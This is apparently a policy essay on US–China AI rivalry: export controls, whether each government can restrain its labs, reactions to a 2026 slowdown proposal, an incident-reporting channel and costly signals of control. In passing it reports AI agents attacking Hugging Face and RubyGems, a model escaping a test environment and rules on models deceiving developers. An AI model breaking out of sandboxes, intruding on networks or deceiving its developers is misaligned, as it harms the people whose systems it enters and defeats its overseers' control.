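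Controls on individual companies are hard to apply when officials cannot tell which buyers will pass technology to the army. A listed company can also keep buying through a new company with a different name. A country-wide rule closes this loophole but affects many firms that do no military work. Kot cites a study of Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 in which private technology companies made up 60.8 per cent of the known suppliers. Kot also cites official Chinese figures showing that less than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. The years and definitions differ, but the figures can both be true because a small share of private firms could make up most of the army's AI suppliers.

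### From embargo to country-wide controls

Kot treats the years from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao as one long period of reform and looser American controls. The table splits that period at 1989, when the army's attack on protesters in Beijing changed relations with Washington.

| Period | Chinese industry | American controls | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1971 | State planners ran the economy and gave priority to heavy industry and defence | Near-total embargo | Korean War and general hostility |
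| 1971 to 1989 | Market reforms began, but the state still dominated heavy industry | Gradual loosening and some military sales | A shared Soviet enemy |
| 1989 to 2012 | Private firms grew, and arms makers entered civilian markets | Arms embargo, but continued sales of dual-use technology to civilian buyers | Competition from foreign suppliers |
| Since 2012 | Xi tightened party control and promoted military-civil fusion | More listed companies, then country-wide limits on advanced chips | Wider strategic rivalry |

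During the first period, American officials assumed that anything China gained through trade would eventually help its army. The US embargo on China was harsher than the one on the Soviet Union, and the United States kept it after its allies had resumed limited trade.

The policy of separating civilian from military buyers became important in the 1990s. In 1996 the Commerce Department let American companies sell Chinese civilian users computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence. The limit for military users was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving civilian sales and refusing those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. It also let trusted civilian buyers obtain certain goods without individual licences. Kot cites an estimate that $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved controlled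 dual-use technology, and that 97.9 per cent of those exports were shipped without a licence.

Some buyers were hard to classify. In 2005 a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, formed a joint venture with the American defence contractor Harris. The venture reportedly made both private radio systems and military-grade communications switches. Kot thinks the Chinese group's commercial manner helped it attract foreign partners, until the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2020.

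Washington created the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction, and later extended it to other national security threats. By April 2025 it contained 1,065 Chinese entries, almost as many as Russia's 1,083 and far more than the 185 for the third-ranked United Arab Emirates. The chip controls of October 2022 instead covered China as a whole. According to Kot, officials had lost confidence that they could stop military use by targeting individual buyers.

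### How well the history fits

In the 1980s, the Chinese state controlled industry far more tightly than it does now, yet the United States sold China equipment for making artillery ammunition, torpedoes and radar, and helped to modernize its fighter aircraft. Kot explains that Washington wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to separate civilian buyers from military ones. State control was not threatening while Washington was content with how Beijing would use the technology. This fits the model of the credibility–threat dilemma, in which control becomes threatening only when the rival fears the government's intentions.

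The next period is harder to reconcile with a simple link between distinguishability and export controls. Chinese defence companies were moving into civilian markets and looking for foreign partners, which made them harder to classify. Relations also worsened after 1989 and during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Yet Washington kept loosening controls on dual-use technology. Kot partly attributes this to reforms that made Chinese companies look more independent, and to Western overconfidence that China was becoming a liberal market economy. European and Japanese companies would also have taken the sales that American companies gave up, so Washington may have loosened controls without feeling safer.

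Party control, military-civil fusion and strategic rivalry have all grown together since 2012, so we cannot separate their effects by studying one country's history. An official who already feared China might have noticed its party committees more and interpreted them less generously. Kot raises the possibility that a general sense of threat lies behind both the perception and the controls, and suggests that further research test this by holding that sense of threat constant.

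After Kot finished the thesis, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, even though Xi had not loosened his hold on Chinese companies. That also counts against a close link.

Kot accepts that findings from a single case may not apply elsewhere. The thesis treats distinguishability as something observers perceive, which suits a study of American policy but does not show how independent Chinese companies really were. It also leaves out Chinese perceptions of American firms, partly because Kot thinks Beijing's suspicion of the United States has varied less. This gap matters because scholars Kot cites find that public and private defence innovation are more closely mixed in the United States than in China.

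### Restraint without direction

In principle, a government could escape the dilemma if it could prove that it had the power to restrain its firms but lacked the power to direct them. Let r be the rival's estimate of the first power and d its estimate of the second. The expected loss becomes:

d·h·S + (1 − r)(1 − v)·F

Now, more power to restrain always lowers the loss, and more power to direct always raises it. With the earlier numbers and h at 0.5, the loss is 3.6 if both powers are at 0.3 and 4.8 if both are at 0.9. Raising only the power to restrain, r, from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 3.6 to 1.8, which would reassure even a fairly suspicious rival.

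Part of that gain disappears because a government can cheat by doing nothing. If it secretly wants a forbidden model and an ambitious lab is already training one, it can let the lab continue. Its power to restrain labs helps the rival only if it intends to use that power. In the example, this halves the benefit of raising r, from 1.8 to 0.9.

The two powers are also hard to separate in practice. Triolo notes that President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which Pentagon officials later threatened to use against Anthropic. A Chinese analyst could reasonably see the reporting rules as a step towards the Pentagon's later demand.

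Triolo expects American control to grow in stages through "soft nationalization", in which the state gains authority over a lab's access, security and releases without owning it. First the government learns more about training runs and computing clusters. Then it gains a say over training, access and release. Later it may draw the labs into secret development work and decide how they use some of their computing power. The first two stages mainly help a government restrain a lab, while the third lets it direct one. Triolo does not think all three stages are inevitable, but a rival cannot easily tell where the process will stop. He warns that if Washington treats advanced AI mainly as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between the labs and the government as containment, and every safety standard as a possible way to exclude China.

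A government's power over releases is much less reassuring to a rival than power over training. Stopping a lab from training a model keeps it from everyone, while a finished model that the lab can't release may still be available to the lab and the state. When Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Chinese officials had reason to ask whether American agencies could still use the models after everyone else had lost access.

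The closest a government could come to separating the power to restrain a lab from the power to direct it would be a regulator that could cut off the computing power for a training run but had no right to use the model or see its parameters. Beijing could set one up, but Washington would struggle to believe the two powers were separate, because the party leads both the regulators and the army and no court could keep them apart. American courts can sometimes limit what officials demand of a lab, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. But they cannot stop a lab from willingly helping the NSA, so Beijing would still have much of its original fear even if it were convinced that the law limited Washington's power to direct labs.

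## How each side received the other's promises of restraint in 2026

Between September and November 2026, American lab heads, Chinese regulators and both presidents each offered some form of restraint on AI. Most of the published replies were about the terms of these offers rather than whether either government could control its companies.

### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the AI industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, labs had begun using AI to build its own successors, and progress could outpace their ability to control it. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wanted labs to spend longer on testing and safeguards without stopping training, and thought even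 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, much the same access as its employees, so that they could check how it trained its models and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and did not promise to slow down alone.

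Amodei attached conditions about China, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that these measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. This combination has a logic, because American labs can risk slowing down only if nobody is about to overtake them. But it meant inviting Beijing to join a slowdown during which China would fall further behind.

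Altman and Musk backed the proposal within a day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and in *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay came out. On September 14 Trump rejected the idea as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

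### The replies from Beijing

Global Times responded first, in a September 13 editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, as quoted in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the newspaper said the real purpose was to preserve Washington's hegemony in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

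China Daily followed on September 14 with an editorial that called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that China Daily also linked the proposal to government policy, arguing that restrictions on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies, so the restrictions were now moving to software.

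Asked about the essay the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody. He did not discuss whether American labs obey the US government.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on September 13 in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. He named the American models he considered dangerous and complained that some countries cite national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Washington Post, presents this as a direct response to Amodei, but the passage it quotes does not mention him, and a minister is unlikely to have written a journal article in the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Chen was more likely expressing a complaint he already had about American policy.

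### Distrust of the terms and distrust of control

Both newspapers treated the labs' proposal as part of an American national strategy, which fits the view that labs serve Washington. Neither seems to have offered evidence that officials were involved, and Trump's rejection on September 14 is hard to reconcile with that idea. The word "coordinated" has more support because Amodei had openly asked the labs to coordinate. But Musk had sued OpenAI, and Altman and Amodei were competing for the same customers, so their agreement on one proposal is weak evidence of a standing alliance. A Chinese reader could still argue that Trump and Amodei disagreed only about method, because both wanted the United States to stay ahead.

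Alberto makes the same kind of mistake about China by attributing the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, when it came from a Global Times editorial. The newspaper answers to the party, so Beijing presumably had no objection to the phrase, but an editorial written within a day of the essay does not show what Xi thought.

For a separate article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Global Times interviewed specialists whose objections were more precise. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the essay contradictory, because Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics research programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains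 political importance and a higher valuation by persuading people that its technology will decide the fate of nations.

Xiang's complaint and most of the two editorials depend on the essay's section on China. Liu's objection concerns the company's motives, so it would stand without that section. None of the three argued that American labs would break a promise to slow down or that Washington could not hold them to it. Among Chinese comments on the slowdown, the closest to that argument was the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down.

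Better proof of Washington's control would not have made Amodei's offer acceptable to Beijing. If Beijing had been certain that the US government could enforce every part of the plan, it would have been equally certain that the chip restrictions would hold and that the American lead would grow. In the credibility–threat model, the rival loses when somebody cheats or ignores the agreement, but under this plan China would have lost even if everybody had kept their word.

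Several people outside the Chinese government reached a similar conclusion. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told NPR that Beijing would want to know what cooperation on safety means while Washington restricts its computing power. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thought Washington should use the threat of throttling to win a mutual agreement, which would make the restrictions negotiable. In the letter *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci blamed the wording more than the policies. He cited research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that it did not study leaders.

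Some of the strongest distrust came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who published a personal essay on September 13 that spread widely in China. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of it. Liu feared that a few technology companies would control the best AI, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wrote that he kept working on technology he expected to replace him because other companies would carry on if he stopped.

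Liu distrusted the companies, so a promise from Washington to restrain them might reassure him more than one from Amodei. One researcher's essay does not show what DeepSeek or the Chinese government thinks, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it. However, the online comments that ChinaTalk describes were overwhelmingly supportive.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A law would partly meet the objection that a company can abandon a voluntary pledge when keeping it becomes expensive. But Amodei still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so Xiang's criticism would still apply.

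### China's framework of September 14

On the day that China Daily dismissed the American executives, China's cybersecurity standards body released a new version of its AI safety governance framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it was helping to improve itself. This was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The framework also called for vigilance about the possibility that AI could develop faster than people could anticipate or control.

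Chinese regulators had been moving in this direction for two years. The first version of the framework, from September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The version from a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing a loss of control a principle of governance. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

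These measures are weaker than a promise of restraint. A government can tell its companies to watch for dangerous behaviour without limiting how capable their models become, and it can relax a domestic rule without breaking a promise to anyone abroad. CNA notes that Beijing has not joined the calls for a slowdown and has spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry. Beijing also has not proposed putting independent monitors inside labs, and relies instead on developers' obligations, official standards, security assessments and outside testing.

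CNA's best evidence that Beijing can hold companies back comes from 2023, when Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules. The companies wanted to launch, so the delay is good evidence that Beijing can hold back a product. But it is little evidence of control over training, because the companies could keep improving their models while they waited.

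American officials seem to have given the framework hardly any public attention. Trump's statements that day were about the American slowdown proposal and the danger of losing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later called Chinese models "dangerous", but he was talking about their use in cyberattacks. No official appears to have cited the party-state's control over its labs as a reason to believe or doubt the framework.

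The American commentator Hanania reasons from state control in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, although he is writing about Amodei's proposal. He observes that the Chinese state readily uses force to suppress things it considers harmful, and asks why it is not already trying to slow AI research. Anyone who assumes the state has this much control must see Beijing's inaction as a choice. They will also give little weight to a document about vigilance, since such a powerful government could simply act.

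Hanania's example supports this reasoning less than it seems to. He mentions a Chinese version of a video game trailer that blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage, but thinks somebody probably did this before any official asked. Companies may anticipate what officials would object to in a trailer because those objections are well known and companies lose little by complying. A lab that gave up a training run would lose far more, and would first need to know that officials wanted it to stop.

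Unwillingness probably explains Beijing's inaction in this case better than a lack of control over its labs does. CNA says Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful technology that they can govern with standards and supervision. A government that believes this, and wants AI to drive its economy, has little reason to order a slowdown even if every lab would obey.

In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is. If he is right, neither government could easily show that its labs had slowed down, even if it controlled them firmly.

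### A channel for reporting incidents

The presidents' agreement in September required much less of either side. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and that the proposal did not include chip controls. He thus avoided the condition that had most damaged Amodei's offer. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the officials' talks before the summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

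Xi was receptive. In the Chinese account of the summit, he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). China Daily had also been friendlier to talks between governments than to the executives' plan. Its editorial attacking the "coordinated play" called the planned dialogue an opportunity for practical engagement.

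*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two governments published. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" where Beijing promised it "in November", but these differences are trivial. More importantly, neither government said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

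Trump gave Beijing some reason to expect little restraint from the United States. After the summit he refused to slow American AI development, and CBS News quotes him as saying of cooperation with China, "I'm not looking to open it up."

### Why companies must report first

Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents before it could warn the other. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to do the work. He thought a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

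The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on covers only the last step of a warning, the call from one government to the other. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, the lab would first have to notice and tell an American agency, which would then have to judge the incident serious enough to call Beijing. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' attack on RubyGems. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington might have been unable to warn Beijing because it did not know about the attack.

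Some incident reporting is already required in both countries. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office and under a narrow definition. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though those rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own systems. A Chinese lab whose agent had broken into another organization's network abroad might not think the rules applied. Labs in either country would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and might fear that a report would reveal how their systems work. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

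Keeping this kind of promise requires a narrower power than enforcing a limit on training. Officials must be able to make a lab promptly disclose something embarrassing, even if they cannot stop its work. The RubyGems case suggests that Washington could not count on such disclosure in 2026. There is no comparable public case for Beijing, which could mean that Chinese labs report promptly or that their failures remain secret.

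Beliefs about control would also affect how a government interpreted the call. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a ministry's network by accident, Chinese officials who think the labs serve Washington would suspect a cover story. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Washington would want Beijing to see its labs as independent after an accident, but as obedient when it signed a limit on training.

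Americans would face the equivalent question if a Chinese agent caused the damage. If the lab hid the incident from Beijing and Beijing therefore stayed silent, anyone who believes that Chinese companies cannot act without the party's approval would assume that Beijing was hiding it.

### What the November meeting produced

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury Department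 had written the rule with the National Security Council. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on it, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Press accounts from the following days do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, an agreed definition of an incident, or the offices that would run the channel. The presidents held an exchange in November, as promised, but there is no public sign that it made the channel usable.

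Bessent described the most specific result in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying both presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it rests mainly on Bessent's word, because the remarks Xinhua attributed to Xi do not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

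A promise about military decisions also depends less on control over companies, because armies decide how to launch operations and both presidents command their armies. A rival might fear that the other side's army would break the promise, but it would have little reason to worry about a lab breaking it.

Trump's announcement of November 20 could matter more for the labs. He told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, two months after he had rejected any slowdown. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. In the same briefing he said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He evidently assumed he could restrain the companies on a matter worth billions of dollars to them, though the announcement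 does not prove that he could.

Chinese doubts about American promises in November centred on politics in Washington. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing attributed the new chip restrictions to divisions within the administration, and therefore wanted to stay close to Trump. They did not treat the US government as a single actor, which counts against a simple version of Jervis's hypothesis. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Trump had two years left in office, and Democrats in the new Congress were expected to press for stricter chip controls. Congress had weakened a president's promise to Soviet leaders in 1975.

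American analysts expected modest results for similar reasons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought competition left little room for more because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University hoped for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. That would at least lead each government to tell the other what power it has over its labs.

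In the table, "documented" means a cell is based on published statements, "thin" means it is based on a single commentator or on indirect wording, and "unknown" means there is no good public evidence.

| Who promises what | What the rival believes about control | How the rival reads the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and other lab heads: slower progress | The labs pursue Washington's aims (thin, since state media imply this more than they argue it) | Containment of China and commercial self-interest (documented) |
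| Chinese regulators: measures against loss of control | Beijing can suppress whatever it considers harmful (thin) | Officials' reading (unknown) |
| Trump: an incident channel and joint guardrails | Whether Washington can make its labs report or hold back (unknown) | Welcome, but unlikely to end American efforts to hold China back (documented) |
| Xi: the same channel and guardrails | Whether Beijing can make its labs report or hold back (unknown) | Useful for managing risks while competition continues (documented) |

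## Signals that could show a government controls its AI firms

The November summit left each government with little public evidence that the other could make its AI labs hold back. To provide that evidence, a government would have to do something that a government without control would find impossible or not worth doing. A statement would not be enough, because a government would claim to control its labs whether it did or not.

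### How much an act can prove

To judge how informative an act is, an analyst can compare two probabilities: how likely the government would be to act this way if it controlled its labs, and how likely if it did not. Statisticians call the first divided by the second the likelihood ratio, and use it to update a belief:

odds of control after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

How strongly an act signals control depends heavily on whether a government without control could stage it. To use invented numbers, suppose an American analyst puts the chance that Beijing controls its labs at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. Beijing then announces that it has stopped a lab's profitable training run. If the analyst thinks that a government with control would announce this in 60 per cent of such cases and a government without control in only 10 per cent, the odds are multiplied by 6, to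 18 to 7, which is a 72 per cent chance. But the analyst may suspect that the lab had dropped the run for its own reasons and that Beijing was taking the credit. If a government without control would make the same announcement in 50 per cent of cases, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2, and the chance rises to 34 per cent.

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) similarly argues that a credible signal of intentions must leave a dishonest sender worse off but need not do the same to an honest one. Yoder adds that most of the signals available to states trying to show peaceful intentions, such as disarming, leave even an honest state more vulnerable.

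### Four kinds of costly signal

Most of this theory comes from research on war and crises. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty if they back down, such as punishment by voters. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

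*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of costly signal, based on instalment costs and reducible costs. If a country builds a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost, but the country must also pay to run the base for years, which Quek calls an instalment cost. A reducible cost is one the sender pays at the outset and can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, the other three kinds made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low.

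Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The last column of the table addresses a different question from theirs: whether a government with little power over its labs could send the same signal.

| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Could a government with weak control send it? |
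|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Yes, if it overestimates its control or does not fear the embarrassment |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | Licensing rules or a large testing facility | It could build the facility, but might struggle to refuse a powerful lab a licence |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification, or accounting for chips in data centres | Only while the labs cooperate |
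| Reducible costs | At the outset, but it can recover them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Yes, since labs may want such models anyway |

Fearon's two kinds of signal reveal what a government wants, and so does the reassurance described in Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Kydd argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve cooperation. He applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that stopped its own labs first would take a similar risk, because the rival's labs could use the time to get ahead.

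But a government can have good intentions and still be unable to control its companies. It can show its intentions by making a sacrifice itself, but to show control, it has to impose one on a company that has reason to resist. A national testing centre costs the government money, but it wouldn't demonstrate control because no lab would object to it. Similarly, if Washington asked every lab to pause training for a day, they might all agree because they would lose so little, and Beijing would learn hardly anything about what they would do if the pause lasted a year.

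### Reporting laws and the Illinois audits

Rivals can easily read a law that requires labs to report accidents, but a government can just as easily pass one and not enforce it. If officials punish a lab for hiding something, the law becomes good evidence that the government controls what labs disclose, though not how they train their models.

The most demanding American law of this kind is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every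 year to check whether it has substantially complied.

Several rules make the audits harder to fake. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, and must describe any material departures from the act's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which anyone, including officials in Beijing, could read.

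They would learn only a limited amount about control. The act requires labs to publish and follow safety plans but does not cap a model's size or capability. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than 1 per cent of a year's revenue even for the smallest company covered. A lab might rather pay the fine than abandon a valuable model. The act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the audits would probably reveal little about a lab's work for the NSA.

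The reporting rules have gaps too. Labs must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But if an AI agent broke into another company's network and nobody was hurt, the lab would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Labs might not have to report many of the intrusions that worry Beijing.

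Another difficulty is that Beijing negotiates with the federal government, while these laws come from the states. The state laws do have national reach. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their laws essentially a national framework. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A Chinese analyst could conclude that American labs are subject to state law but that the president does not want them to be.

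A federal law would be a better signal, and Illinois has said it will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own. The Illinois act has not produced any audits yet. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to prepare. But the delay also means that Beijing must wait until 2028 to see whether a lab gives an auditor more access than the lab would like.

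### Chinese registration and security assessments

China's rules come closer to a licence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the new US-China talks on AI began, describes registration with the Cyberspace Administration as the main way generative AI services get clearance. Developers of the large models behind these services must also undergo a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard called for them to test a model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The model should answer at least 90 per cent of these acceptably and refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions in a separate test.

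These assessments can delay a company against its will. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company had to guess what to change, and the process took months. This is good evidence that Beijing can restrain what labs offer to the public, because the company wanted to launch. It is not evidence that Beijing can restrain the models labs train for internal use.

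The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the AI services it has registered, but not of those it has turned down. Siddiqui and colleagues cite research that contrasts China's licensing of certain AI systems with an American approach based on prohibitions. When Washington bans a product that is already on sale, the ban is easy to see, but when a Chinese regulator withholds approval, the product doesn't appear. An American analyst who counts public interventions would therefore tend to underestimate Beijing's power over releases.

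The registration system also signals that the government can direct AI firms. The head of the Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. His agency decides whether a model may be released, and its tests also influence what the model says about politics. An American who learned how strictly the agency enforces these tests might trust a Chinese promise more, but would also have more reason to avoid Chinese models.

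### Punishing a favoured lab

A government that punishes a company it dislikes may only be retaliating. The suspension of Fable 5 cost Anthropic money, but the Trump administration had been fighting the company for months. A Chinese analyst could not infer that Washington would do the same to OpenAI, whose chief executive joined Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project. An order that stopped OpenAI from training a profitable model would be more convincing evidence of control. The obvious Chinese equivalent would be an order stopping one of DeepSeek's training runs. State investors have put almost 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, so the state and the company's founder would both lose, and the order would be evidence of intention as well as control.

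A halted release is the easiest of these acts to observe, but it is weak evidence of control if the company didn't want to release the model anyway. A lab whose model did badly in tests might welcome an order that let it blame the government for the delay. Chinese companies that delayed their chatbots in 2023 also had little to fear from OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in China. A Chinese lab would lose much more by waiting now that it competes for customers around the world.

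Share prices can partly show whether a government order hurt a company. Zhipu and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and Anthropic went public in November. If a company's shares fell sharply on news of an order, investors evidently thought the order was costly and had not expected it. They could still be wrong if officials had secretly promised the company a contract or cheap computing power in return. A long loss of customers to competitors would be harder to fake, because the government could not easily bring those customers back.

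Enforcement like this also advertises the power to direct, since the same threat could make a lab work for the army.

### Inspecting labs and their training runs

Outsiders can examine many Chinese models without permission because the labs publish the parameters. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by CNA. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but not whether Beijing could have stopped Moonshot from training it.

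The leading American labs keep their parameters secret, so inspectors need access. Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators, but it did so voluntarily, so Beijing can't infer anything from this about Washington's power. A better test would be for the government to make a reluctant lab admit them. Inspections could limit what is disclosed by following the Illinois act, which lets companies require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Those precautions would not satisfy an intelligence service worried about inspectors from the rival's government, who could remember what they had read.

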